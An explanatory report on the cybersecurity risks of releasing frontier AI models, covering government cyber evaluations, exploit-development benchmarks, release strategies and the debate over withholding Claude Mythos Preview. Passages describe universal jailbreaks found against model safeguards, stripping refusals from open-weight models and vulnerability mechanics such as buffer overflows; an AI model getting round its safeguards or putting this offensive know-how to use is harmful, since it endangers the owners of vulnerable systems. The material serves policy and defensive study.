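# Cybersecurity Risks of Releasing Highly Capable AI Models, and How Governments Assess Them

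## How AI models find and exploit software flaws, and what releasing a model means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write computer code as part of their general training. The most capable can now find unknown flaws in widely used software, and some can write code that uses those flaws to break into computer systems. This skill is as useful for attacking software as for repairing it, so a company that trains such a model has to decide who may use it. Governments have begun to test these models, sometimes before the public gets them, to judge how much harm a release could do.

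In Britain and the United States, four public bodies come up repeatedly in that work:

- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI for short) is the British government body that tests frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of their day. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research covering more than 30 of them.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing body in the US Department of Commerce, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sometimes works jointly with the British, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model.
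- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence service. It breaks into foreign networks and also protects the government's own classified ones.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the civilian networks of the US government and can order federal agencies to fix a flaw by a set date.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. One of the oldest kinds is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory, called a buffer, to hold an input of, say, 16 bytes. If the programmer forgot to check the input's length and someone sends 200 bytes, the program keeps writing past the end of the buffer into adjacent memory. That memory often includes the address of the instruction the computer should run next. Random input will usually crash the program,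 but an attacker can craft the input to replace that address with one that makes the computer run the attacker's instructions. Buffer overflows belong to a family of errors called memory-safety flaws, which are common in C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, because these languages leave the length check to the programmer.

OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much internet software relies on, had an overflow of this kind in the code that reads certain encrypted messages. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE reported it to the OpenSSL project on 14 December 2025. According to AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow*, the company's AI system found it and the other 11 vulnerabilities in the same OpenSSL release. Some of the 12 dated back as far as 1998, in code that experts constantly test and review.

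At that point the flaw was a zero-day, meaning no fix existed. Fort followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and withholds the details until a fix is out or a deadline passes. Deadlines vary. Anthropic, which makes Claude, allows 90 days plus a further 45 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). OpenSSL needed 44 days, and published a patch by Igor Ustinov on 27 January 2026 with an advisory, which is reproduced in full by Openwall (2026), the host of a mailing list on open-source security. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-15467.

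A published patch protects only the people who install it, and it also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Carlini and colleagues therefore call the patch "a roadmap to the bug", and they attribute a large share of real-world harm to flaws that already have a fix. Two days after the OpenSSL advisory, the security vendor Orca Security (2026) knew of no public exploit or confirmed attack, but it warned that two older versions of the library, which the project no longer supports, would probably never get a patch. In February an engineer reported that a second type of message triggered the same flaw, so people who had put off upgrading because they never handled the first type may have been exposed. By 1 April, *#VU122076 Stack-based buffer overflow in OpenSSL* (Cybersecurity Help, 2026) listed a public exploit.

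A flaw can go from discovery to attack in less than three weeks. In December 2025 engineers at the database company MongoDB found a flaw, nicknamed MongoBleed, that let anyone on the internet read leftover data in a server's memory without logging in. Censys' *December 27 Advisory* says this data could include login credentials. The engineers detected the problem on 12 December and, by MongoDB's own timeline, were patching the company's cloud service between 15 and 17 December, before they told the public. Customers who ran the database on their own machines had to wait for the advisory of 19 December and then install the patch themselves. Beazley Security's *Critical Information Disclosure Vulnerability in MongoDB (CVE-2025-14847)* reports that on 24 December a security firm published enough detail to build an attack, and on 25 December an engineer at another company posted exploit code.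 Attacks were under way by 29 December. That day CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 19 January to patch, according to SiliconANGLE's *US and Australian agencies warn MongoBleed vulnerability in MongoDB is under active* (2025).

The exposure window is the time when attackers can use a flaw and defenders have not yet installed the fix. A federal agency that took all the time it was allowed to install the fix would have run a vulnerable database for 25 days after the exploit code became public.

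### Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery from exploit development, which much of the public debate blurs together. An attacker starting from nothing needs both. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weak spot in a program, for instance by reading the code and noticing a missing length check. Exploit development means working out the exact input that uses a known weak spot to make the program do something forbidden.

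Exploiting a flaw is often harder than finding it, because designers of modern systems expect flaws and add defenses that make them harder to exploit. Linux, for example, places its core code at a random position in memory each time it starts, so an attacker with a flaw that allows writing to memory doesn't know where to write. The attacker needs a second flaw that reveals the layout, and sometimes a third and a fourth, chained in the right order.

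A model can be good at finding software flaws but bad at exploiting them. When Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, to look for flaws in the Firefox browser, all 112 reports they sent to Firefox proved to be real bugs. But Carlini and colleagues write that the model turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, did far better on exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names that as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not offer the model to the general public.

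The evidence is also stronger for claims that a new model is much better at writing exploits than for claims that it is much better at finding flaws. Exploit development is easy to score because testers can give the model a known flaw and check whether its attack works. Epoch AI could combine about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single index. However, a model may have read about an old flaw during training and remember the answer. Discovering a real zero-day rules that out, but the best models were already near the maximum score on every public test that Epoch AI found for spotting flaws in source code. The remaining measure is the number of vulnerabilities that companies report, which rises whenever people spend more on looking, whichever model they use.

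### How a model works through a search

To find and exploit software flaws, developers run a model as an agent, which means they connect it to tools and repeatedly let it act and see the results. The program that connects the model to the tools is called a scaffold, and it can be very simple. Carlini and colleagues put the target program and its source code in a sealed-off environment without internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code and guesses where a flaw might be. It runs the program with input meant to trigger the flaw, looks at what happens, perhaps adds debugging code, and revises its guess. Finally, it either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem and a small working demonstration.

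To cover a large project, the researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold a serious flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles raw data from the internet gets a 5. They then had separate copies of the agent search different files, starting with the highest-rated. A final copy read the reports and threw out the trivial ones. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

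AI agents are especially good at finding memory-safety flaws because they can check their own findings. Standard tools report an error when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. These tools don't detect a logic flaw, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, so both the model and the people checking its reports have to work out what the program was meant to do.

Checking also helps explain why spending more on computing finds more flaws. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and a token budget caps how many one attempt may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes two ways to use a bigger budget. One is a longer run, which gives the agent room to explore, notice mistakes and recover. The other is to make more attempts, since an attacker needs only one to work. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent,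 the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts miss some of the same things, so the true gain is likely smaller.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing company Irregular found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In the paper's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget grew from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the highest budget cost around $10. Older models had gained much less from extra tokens because they lost track of what they were doing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*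 found the same logarithmic pattern in simulated attacks on whole networks, with no plateau.

The token budget matters more for harder tasks. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A government test with a small budget will therefore cut off the long tasks that a serious attack requires, and a model may fail only because the testers stopped too early.

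### The rise in ability since 2023

In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, which call for less than a year of experience. By late 2025 they solved half. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires ten years of experience; a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute also tracks the length of the tasks models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* These figures come from self-contained exercises, which leave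 out much of what a real attack involves. But results on simulated networks have also improved. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into the institute's most difficult network in every completed run.

### Ways of releasing a model

Most large developers set out in advance what level of ability should trigger extra precautions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, compares these thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Almost all of them are based on uplift, meaning what a model lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow, and nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Meta's threshold also requires that the model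 find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them. The companies have not agreed on how much uplift counts as "significant", so each must use its own judgement. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually adds safeguards or narrows the release.

The narrowest form of release is restricted access, in which the developer offers the model only to vetted organisations, such as the makers of operating systems and browsers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developer knows who the users are and can cut any of them off. It can also release a version with safeguards to the public while giving vetted defenders one with fewer.

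General release means that any customer can use the model. A closed model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers reach it through an app or a paid interface. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor the traffic and block dangerous exchanges) and ban accounts. These safeguards can fail. In every system it has tested, AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Jailbreaking can become much harder, as it did between two models released six months apart, where the expert work required rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. But those requests concerned biological weapons, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block where a request has few innocent uses, and requests to find flaws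 in code have many.

After a closed release, a developer can fix a jailbreak the day someone reports it, tighten the classifiers, or reverse the release by withdrawing the model. Even after a withdrawal, users still have the flaws and exploits they have already collected.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt the model to a particular job, and outside researchers can study it closely. But cheap, basic techniques remove the trained refusals, and whoever runs the model can leave off the monitoring. The developer also cannot patch or recall copies on other people's computers, which makes this the only form of release that cannot be undone.

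Open-weight release also limits what the other forms of release can achieve. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeats the institute's July estimate that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks. If that holds, a developer that restricts a dangerous model to vetted partners gives defenders a head start of several months. After that, anyone with enough computing power will probably be able to run a model with similar abilities.

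## The arguments for and against general release

Companies and analysts disagree about whether giving defenders a head start of a few months justifies delaying everyone else's access to a highly capable model. Some would hold the model back until defenders have had time to use it. Others would release it widely with safeguards and identity checks. A third group thinks restrictions can't last and do harm while they are in place.

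### Hold the model back for now

Anthropic took the cautious view with Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the company's reasons in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted the makers of critical software to fix what they could first. It hoped to offer models like Mythos Preview at scale once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try those safeguards on a less dangerous model.

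One argument against general release is that it would make scarce expertise widely available. USENIX (2019), the computing association, published the security researcher Dave Aitel's argument that vulnerabilities are not scarce, but people who can turn them into working attacks are. A model that writes exploits removes that scarcity. According to the World Economic Forum's *Anthropic’s Mythos moment*, tasks that took specialised teams weeks or months now take hours. Automation also changes which targets are worth attacking. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to the US Congress as head of the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) pointed out that small water, energy and healthcare operators may not have been worth a skilled attacker's time in the past. They may become worth attacking once most of the work is automated.

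Attackers also have a smaller task, since they need only one flaw to get in, while defenders have to close them all. And defenders are slow to patch. The Washington think tank CSIS expects AI to strengthen defence eventually, if defenders adopt it. But its *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* describes a significant risk that attackers will move faster than defenders' existing processes during the transition. On this view, giving only defenders the model for a few months is most valuable at the start, when they have decades of old flaws to fix.

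Outsiders have to take a lot of this on trust. Willison, an independent developer, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought the extra time was a reasonable trade-off, partly because the maintainers of Linux and the widely used program curl were already receiving a flood of AI-written vulnerability reports, many of them good.

### Release it widely, with checks

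OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published the same month, argues for broader access through "controlled acceleration". It rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the tools to a few selected organisations. Ordinary users get a model with default safeguards, while cybersecurity professionals who defend systems can apply for a more permissive one. More permissive access comes with stricter conditions, including identity verification, legal attestations and monitoring. OpenAI can tighten these conditions if abuse rises.

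Two claims support general release. The first is that criminals already get real help from mid-tier models with phishing, reconnaissance and malware, so withholding the best model from defenders leaves them worse equipped against attacks that are already happening. The second is that defence is spread over a huge number of organisations, including state and local governments, hospitals, school districts and water utilities, and limiting access to a few dozen large firms will exclude nearly all of them. It will also exclude the independent researchers who search other companies' products for flaws. About 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), and they did not get Mythos Preview.

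OpenAI concedes that many small hospitals and utilities can't operate a frontier cyber model directly, so it plans to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. This weakens its case for wider access, because a restricted programme could reach them the same way, or could protect them without their involvement by fixing the products they buy. Wider access does more for skilled people who work outside large firms, such as open-source maintainers and bug hunters.

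The plan also depends on telling defenders from attackers. An identity check shows who someone is but not how they intend to use a flaw, and a criminal can steal a vetted user's account. Stricter filters will catch more attackers but also turn away more of the legitimate users whom wide release is meant to help.

### Restriction won't last

In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that blocking a model can only be a temporary measure. They point out that OpenAI was close behind Anthropic, and that a Chinese company soon published an open-weight model that early research found close to both in capability. CSIS reports that most assessments expect China to match the American models in less than a year, if it hasn't already. Ji and Lohn think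 the only lasting answer is to invest in defence. They think governments should lead this investment, because AI companies can find flaws and write patches but cannot safely install them on a fragile, understaffed power grid.

The abilities are also less new than the announcements suggest. Meserole lists earlier cases: a model-based agent that found and patched a flaw in the database SQLite during a US government contest in 2024, 15 zero-days that Berkeley researchers found with commercial models in spring 2025, and about 20 that Google's Big Sleep agent had found by that summer. If anyone could already pay to use a model that finds zero-days, withholding the next one achieves less. But these cases don't show whether the older models would have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview. They also concern discovery, where Mythos Preview's advantage was less clear than in writing exploits.

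Critics of restricted release object that it gives a private company the power to decide who gets to be safe. All twelve of Anthropic's launch partners had their headquarters in the United States, and the company's terms exclude firms controlled from China and Russia. Mosk compares this to an export control, since it distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. A partner could also keep some of the vulnerabilities it finds for its own attacks, and no outsider would know.

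The complaints that restriction is futile and that it favors the chosen firms weaken each other, because if rivals catch up in four months, those firms don't keep their advantage for long. Pointing out that restriction can't last also doesn't answer Anthropic, which agrees and wants to use the time it provides. General release may even shorten that time. Meserole warns of adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets the abilities without the safeguards. A model that anyone can query is easier to distill than one with a few dozen known customers.

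### What a head start is worth

Whether a few months matter depends on how they compare with the time it takes to fix things. For a single flaw, on a single machine, the exposure window is

exposure = max(0, *F* − *E*)

where *F* is the day the machine's owner installs the fix and *E* is the day attackers have a working exploit. If the fix goes in first, the exposure is zero.

In a hypothetical case, everyone gets the model on day 0, and attackers have an exploit on day 7. Defenders find the same flaw, but the software's maker has to write a patch and the machine's owner has to install it, which takes until day 125. The machine is exposed for 125 − 7 = 118 days. If defenders instead get the model on day 0 and attackers get it on day 100, the exploit arrives on day 107, and exposure falls to 125 − 107 = 18 days.

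The result changes a lot with the time it takes to install the fix:

| Fix installed on day | Exposure if everyone starts together | Exposure with a 100-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 days | 0 days |
| 60 | 53 days | 0 days |
| 125 | 118 days | 18 days |
| 200 | 193 days | 93 days |
| 365 | 358 days | 258 days |

A head start can't remove more days of exposure than it lasts. It removes all the exposure for an owner who patches within three months, but only a little over a quarter for one who takes a year. A hospital scanner that never gets a patch stays exposed either way. A short head start therefore mostly protects organisations that already patch quickly, even though the policy is meant to protect the public. The same table shows that, with the head start in place, installing the patch on day 107 instead of day 125 removes the remaining exposure.

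The example overstates the benefit of the head start in one respect, because it assumes that attackers learn nothing until they get the model. They can use the patch to find the flaw. Suppose the maker publishes the patch on day 30, and attackers with older tools need 7 days to turn it into an exploit. A machine patched on day 125 is then exposed from day 37, for 88 days instead of 18. If the attackers need 60 days, the exploit comes on day 90 and the exposure is 35 days. Much of the benefit therefore depends on attackers being slow to write exploits without the new model, even when they know where the flaw is.

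The calculation also assumes that attackers and defenders find the same flaw. If the attackers find a different one, the defenders' work in those 100 days does not protect against it.

### Do vulnerabilities run out?

Long before language models, security researchers debated how much fixing a vulnerability improves security. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, considered whether the NSA should report the flaws it knew of or keep them for spying. He argued that if vulnerabilities are sparse, every repair makes software safer, because the flaw that Americans fix is probably one that Chinese hackers would have used. If they are plentiful, the two sides mostly find different flaws, and fixing one doesn't make the next appreciably harder to find. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, similarly argues that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement,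 while removing one out of six thousand has no detectable effect.

The bleakest evidence comes from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper he presented in 2004. Rescorla considered a researcher who discovers a flaw and has to choose between silence and disclosure. Disclosure comes with a patch, but it also tells every attacker about the flaw, and many users patch late, so it brings a certain cost *C*<sub>pub</sub> from public attacks. Silence costs nothing unless a malicious person finds the flaw too. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing *C*<sub>priv</sub>, followed by the public ones. If *p* is the probability of rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

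*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

If the secret attacks do half as much damage as the public ones, *p* has to exceed two thirds.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla looked for signs that programs run out of flaws as people find them. He took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database and grouped them by the year in which they entered the software. Only the 1999 group showed a clearly significant decline in the rate of discovery. He also followed four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no reliable decline in any. Even when he pooled the data in a way that exaggerated depletion, he estimated the half-life of a vulnerability at about three years. (The paper gives both 2.5 and 3.5 years, and its fitted curve implies 2.8.) He concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and disclosing flaws was worth the effort.

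Rescorla called his data "in quite bad shape", and he could not measure how much effort people put into finding flaws. A steady rate of discovery could therefore mean that the supply of flaws was endless, or that it was shrinking while more people searched. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined the operating system OpenBSD. A later analysis with more data found that its supply of flaws was being depleted, though the depletion began later and was slower than Ozment had first predicted. Two decades later, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Even when people have found nearly all the flaws in a program that known methods can detect, a new method can still find many more.

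Other researchers measured rediscovery directly. The research organisation RAND got access to a private collection of zero-days, and *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defines its "collision rate" as the share that someone else independently finds and discloses in a given period. The key findings, reprinted by the blogger Durusau, put this rate at about 5.7% after a year. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. A seller of zero-days disputed this, telling Motherboard that the average life he saw was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

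A study of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher rate. According to its abstract, reproduced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017), at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of the flaws within a year. For Android, the figure was already 20% within 90 days. RAND's flaws came from a collection whose owners had strong reasons to keep it secret, and its collision rate misses any rediscovery that the second finder also kept secret. Herr and his colleagues used flaws that had become known, which probably over-represents those that are easy to find.

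So the rate depends on which flaws and which searchers one counts. Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but unevenly spread, with some much easier to find than others. He pointed to Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years until two researchers found it within two days of each other. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) seems to offer the best reconciliation. It argues that enough work can clean up a single program such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but that the world's code is vast and programmers add new flaws all the time. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further and argues that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

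AI could change this dispute by raising *p*, the chance that someone else would independently find the same flaw. Rescorla assumed that researchers look in different parts of a program and find flaws in no particular order. When thousands of people point the same model at the same code, their results should overlap far more. This strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws, because attackers with the model would probably have found the ones that defenders find with it. It is also consistent with Rescorla's verdict, which excluded automatic discovery. But the overlap shrinks again if attackers use a different model or spend more on computing.

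Geer suggested estimating the number of flaws in a program with a method biologists use to count frogs. If they catch, mark and release 41 frogs, then catch 62 and find that six have marks, the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424. The same calculation works for two teams that search one program separately. If one team finds 41 flaws and the other finds 62, with six in common, together they have found 97 of about 424. With 30 in common, they have found 73 of about 85. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so its estimate will be too low when two teams use similar models, because they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

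Mosk's study of Anthropic's access programme offers some indirect evidence on whether attackers are running out of flaws to exploit. Firms with Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms without it, and the share of those flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Relative to large firms outside China, the share fell by a similar proportion, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If the total more than doubles and the number exploited stays the same, the share must fall by more than half. Attackers may therefore have kept using about as many flaws as before, while defenders fixed many others. More encouragingly, Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures led to extra attacks, which was the harm that worried Rescorla.

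### What happens when both sides get stronger

General release gives the same tool to attackers and defenders, but the effects don't necessarily cancel out. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) treat the attacker's expected success as a function of what each side invests, and examine how it changes as both investments grow in a fixed ratio. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on undiscovered software flaws, more investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

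For example, a defender who can afford to wall only half a border wastes much of the money, because attackers can walk round the end. While the wall has gaps, extra resources help attackers find them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this stage gap exploitation. They call the next stage, when the defender can cover the whole border, defensive saturation.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has *N* flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which is *Np*(1 − *p*) on average. With 100 flaws, that gives 9 usable flaws when *p* is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Under these assumptions, giving both sides a more capable AI model increases the number of usable flaws until *p* reaches 50%, then reduces it.

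The number of flaws matters just as much. Even when both sides find 99% of them, an attacker facing a program with 100 flaws has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defenders missed. With 10 flaws the chance is about 9%, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. Defenders can find all the flaws in a small, well-studied program, but they may never do so in a sprawling one full of old code, however good the model is.

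The toy model also assumes that defenders can fix every flaw as soon as they find it, which real defenders can't do. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations that have limited capacity for repairs and keep acquiring new flaws, and finds that faster discovery alone is not enough to protect them. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), flaws attract more attackers the longer they stay unpatched. If both sides in that model scale up AI by the same factor, defenders' patching keeps pace but their discovery of flaws doesn't, and attackers overtake them. Equal access can therefore favour attackers if any one step of defence lags.

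Whether current models are better at repair or attack seems to depend on the software. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested models on vulnerabilities that were not public. The models scored higher on repair than on attack in two of the five software environments and lower in three. Some repairs were also incomplete. In 92 of 524 tests, another exploit succeeded after the defender had stopped the first.

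### Compared with what?

Most developers set their thresholds by uplift, and Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a similar test for open-weight models. They ask about marginal risk, meaning how much harm from deliberate misuse these models add to what closed models or older technology already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their test:

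1. Specify the threat.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Show how much the release adds.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and Bommasani judged the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection to be low, reasoning from earlier waves of technology in which defenders had used the same tools as attackers. This was reasonable in 2024, before models could write reliable exploits, and they expected the assessment to change as models and defences did.

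The test is useful because people on both sides have to name a baseline, but it has a weakness when developers release models every few weeks. If each release adds 10% to what attackers can do, each one looks tolerable compared with the last, but after ten releases attackers can do about 2.6 times as much as at the start. Because the baseline moves with every release, someone also has to track the cumulative increase.

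Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, and security people often cite this as proof that openness favours defence, but the comparison can also mislead when applied to AI models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that defenders usually benefit because attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, and because a patch is easy to make, usually works completely and goes out through automatic updates. There is no comparable patch for a newly released model. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing ever more capable models is likely to tilt the balance towards attackers.

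### The facts in dispute

People on all sides want defenders to have these models, and most expect attackers to get them. Much of what divides them is factual, and some of it can be measured:

- How long does a head start last compared with the time it takes to install a fix? If open-weight models follow in four months and most users patch in two, holding a model back works. If users take a year, it mainly helps the careful ones.
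- Would attackers with the same or a similar model find the flaws that defenders have just fixed? Mass discovery makes a program safer only to the extent that the answer is yes, and it may well differ between a browser and a hospital's old database.
- What could an attacker already do with the models on sale the day before? Those who call restriction futile need this to be nearly everything, including the exploit and not just the flaw.
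- Can identity checks and classifiers stop attackers without also stopping the maintainer of a small open-source project? OpenAI's position depends on it. If they can't, wide release means arming both sides or annoying the people it was meant to help.
- Do the organisations left out of a restricted programme still benefit, through safer products, or do attackers simply move on to them?

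## Claude Mythos Preview: the model Anthropic withheld in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

No rule obliged Anthropic to withhold the model. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the announcement, says the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. The case for withholding the model therefore rests on the cyber evidence, and outsiders could check very little of it in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic could not describe them. For some of them it published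 hashes, short codes computed from a document. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the document when it published the hash.

The figure of "thousands" is partly an extrapolation. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues assumed the remaining reports would be about as accurate.

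### Three old flaws

The oldest flaw Anthropic could describe had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It lets an attacker crash, but not take over, any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary internet connections.

One of the flaws is in FFmpeg, a free library that many services use to decode video. FFmpeg divides each picture into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block belongs to. The programmers reserved one number to mark blocks not yet assigned to a slice, but nothing stopped the slice counter from reaching that number. Ordinary videos have too few slices per picture to reach it, but a deliberately malformed video can have enough that a real slice gets the reserved number. The program then treats an empty entry as a neighbouring block and writes outside its own memory. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Automated testing tools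 had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

The third flaw is more serious. It had been in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another free operating system, for 17 years, and it gives complete control of the machine to anyone who can reach that server over the internet. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours, found the flaw and wrote a working exploit, with no human help after the first prompt. But the flaw was unusually easy to exploit, because two defences that normally protect against this kind of overflow did not apply to that code. An outside company had also already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance.

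Linux was harder to exploit. Several thousand scans turned up flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model failed to exploit any of them. It did better when it started with an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it chained two to four flaws to get full control.

Anthropic also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. This work has typically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks, so the result matters for how long users can safely wait to install a published patch. The model may have partly relied on memory, since in a few cases it referred to already published exploit walkthroughs.

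### The Firefox and OSS-Fuzz results

The most quoted number from the announcement is 181, the count of working Firefox exploits that Mythos Preview produced. Anthropic had earlier run the same experiment with Opus 4.6, which produced only two.

According to the system card, the model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in Firefox 147 and made five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all. It had to work out which crashes were useful and build an exploit that could copy a secret file. The test left out the browser's process sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so none of the 181 exploits would have been enough to take over a real user's machine.

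Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes against Firefox used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. Anthropic then removed those two bugs and ran the test again. This time Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in only 4.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in practically none, according to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the system card that takes these results from the card's chart. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one. The 181 successes therefore mostly measure how reliably the model picks the best bug and exploits it. Attackers care a great deal about reliability, but the gain in the range of bugs the model could exploit was much smaller than the ratio of 181 to 2 suggests.

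In Anthropic's other internal test, the model had to find flaws itself in about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding it random input. The model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic graded the worst crash it caused from 1, a basic crash, to 5, a full control-flow hijack, in which the attacker controls which instructions the program runs next. Opus 4.6 caused around 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and reached level 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets. Ten out of 7,000 is a low rate, but each of those hijacks relied on a flaw that the software's maintainers did not know about.

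### Two tests from outside the company

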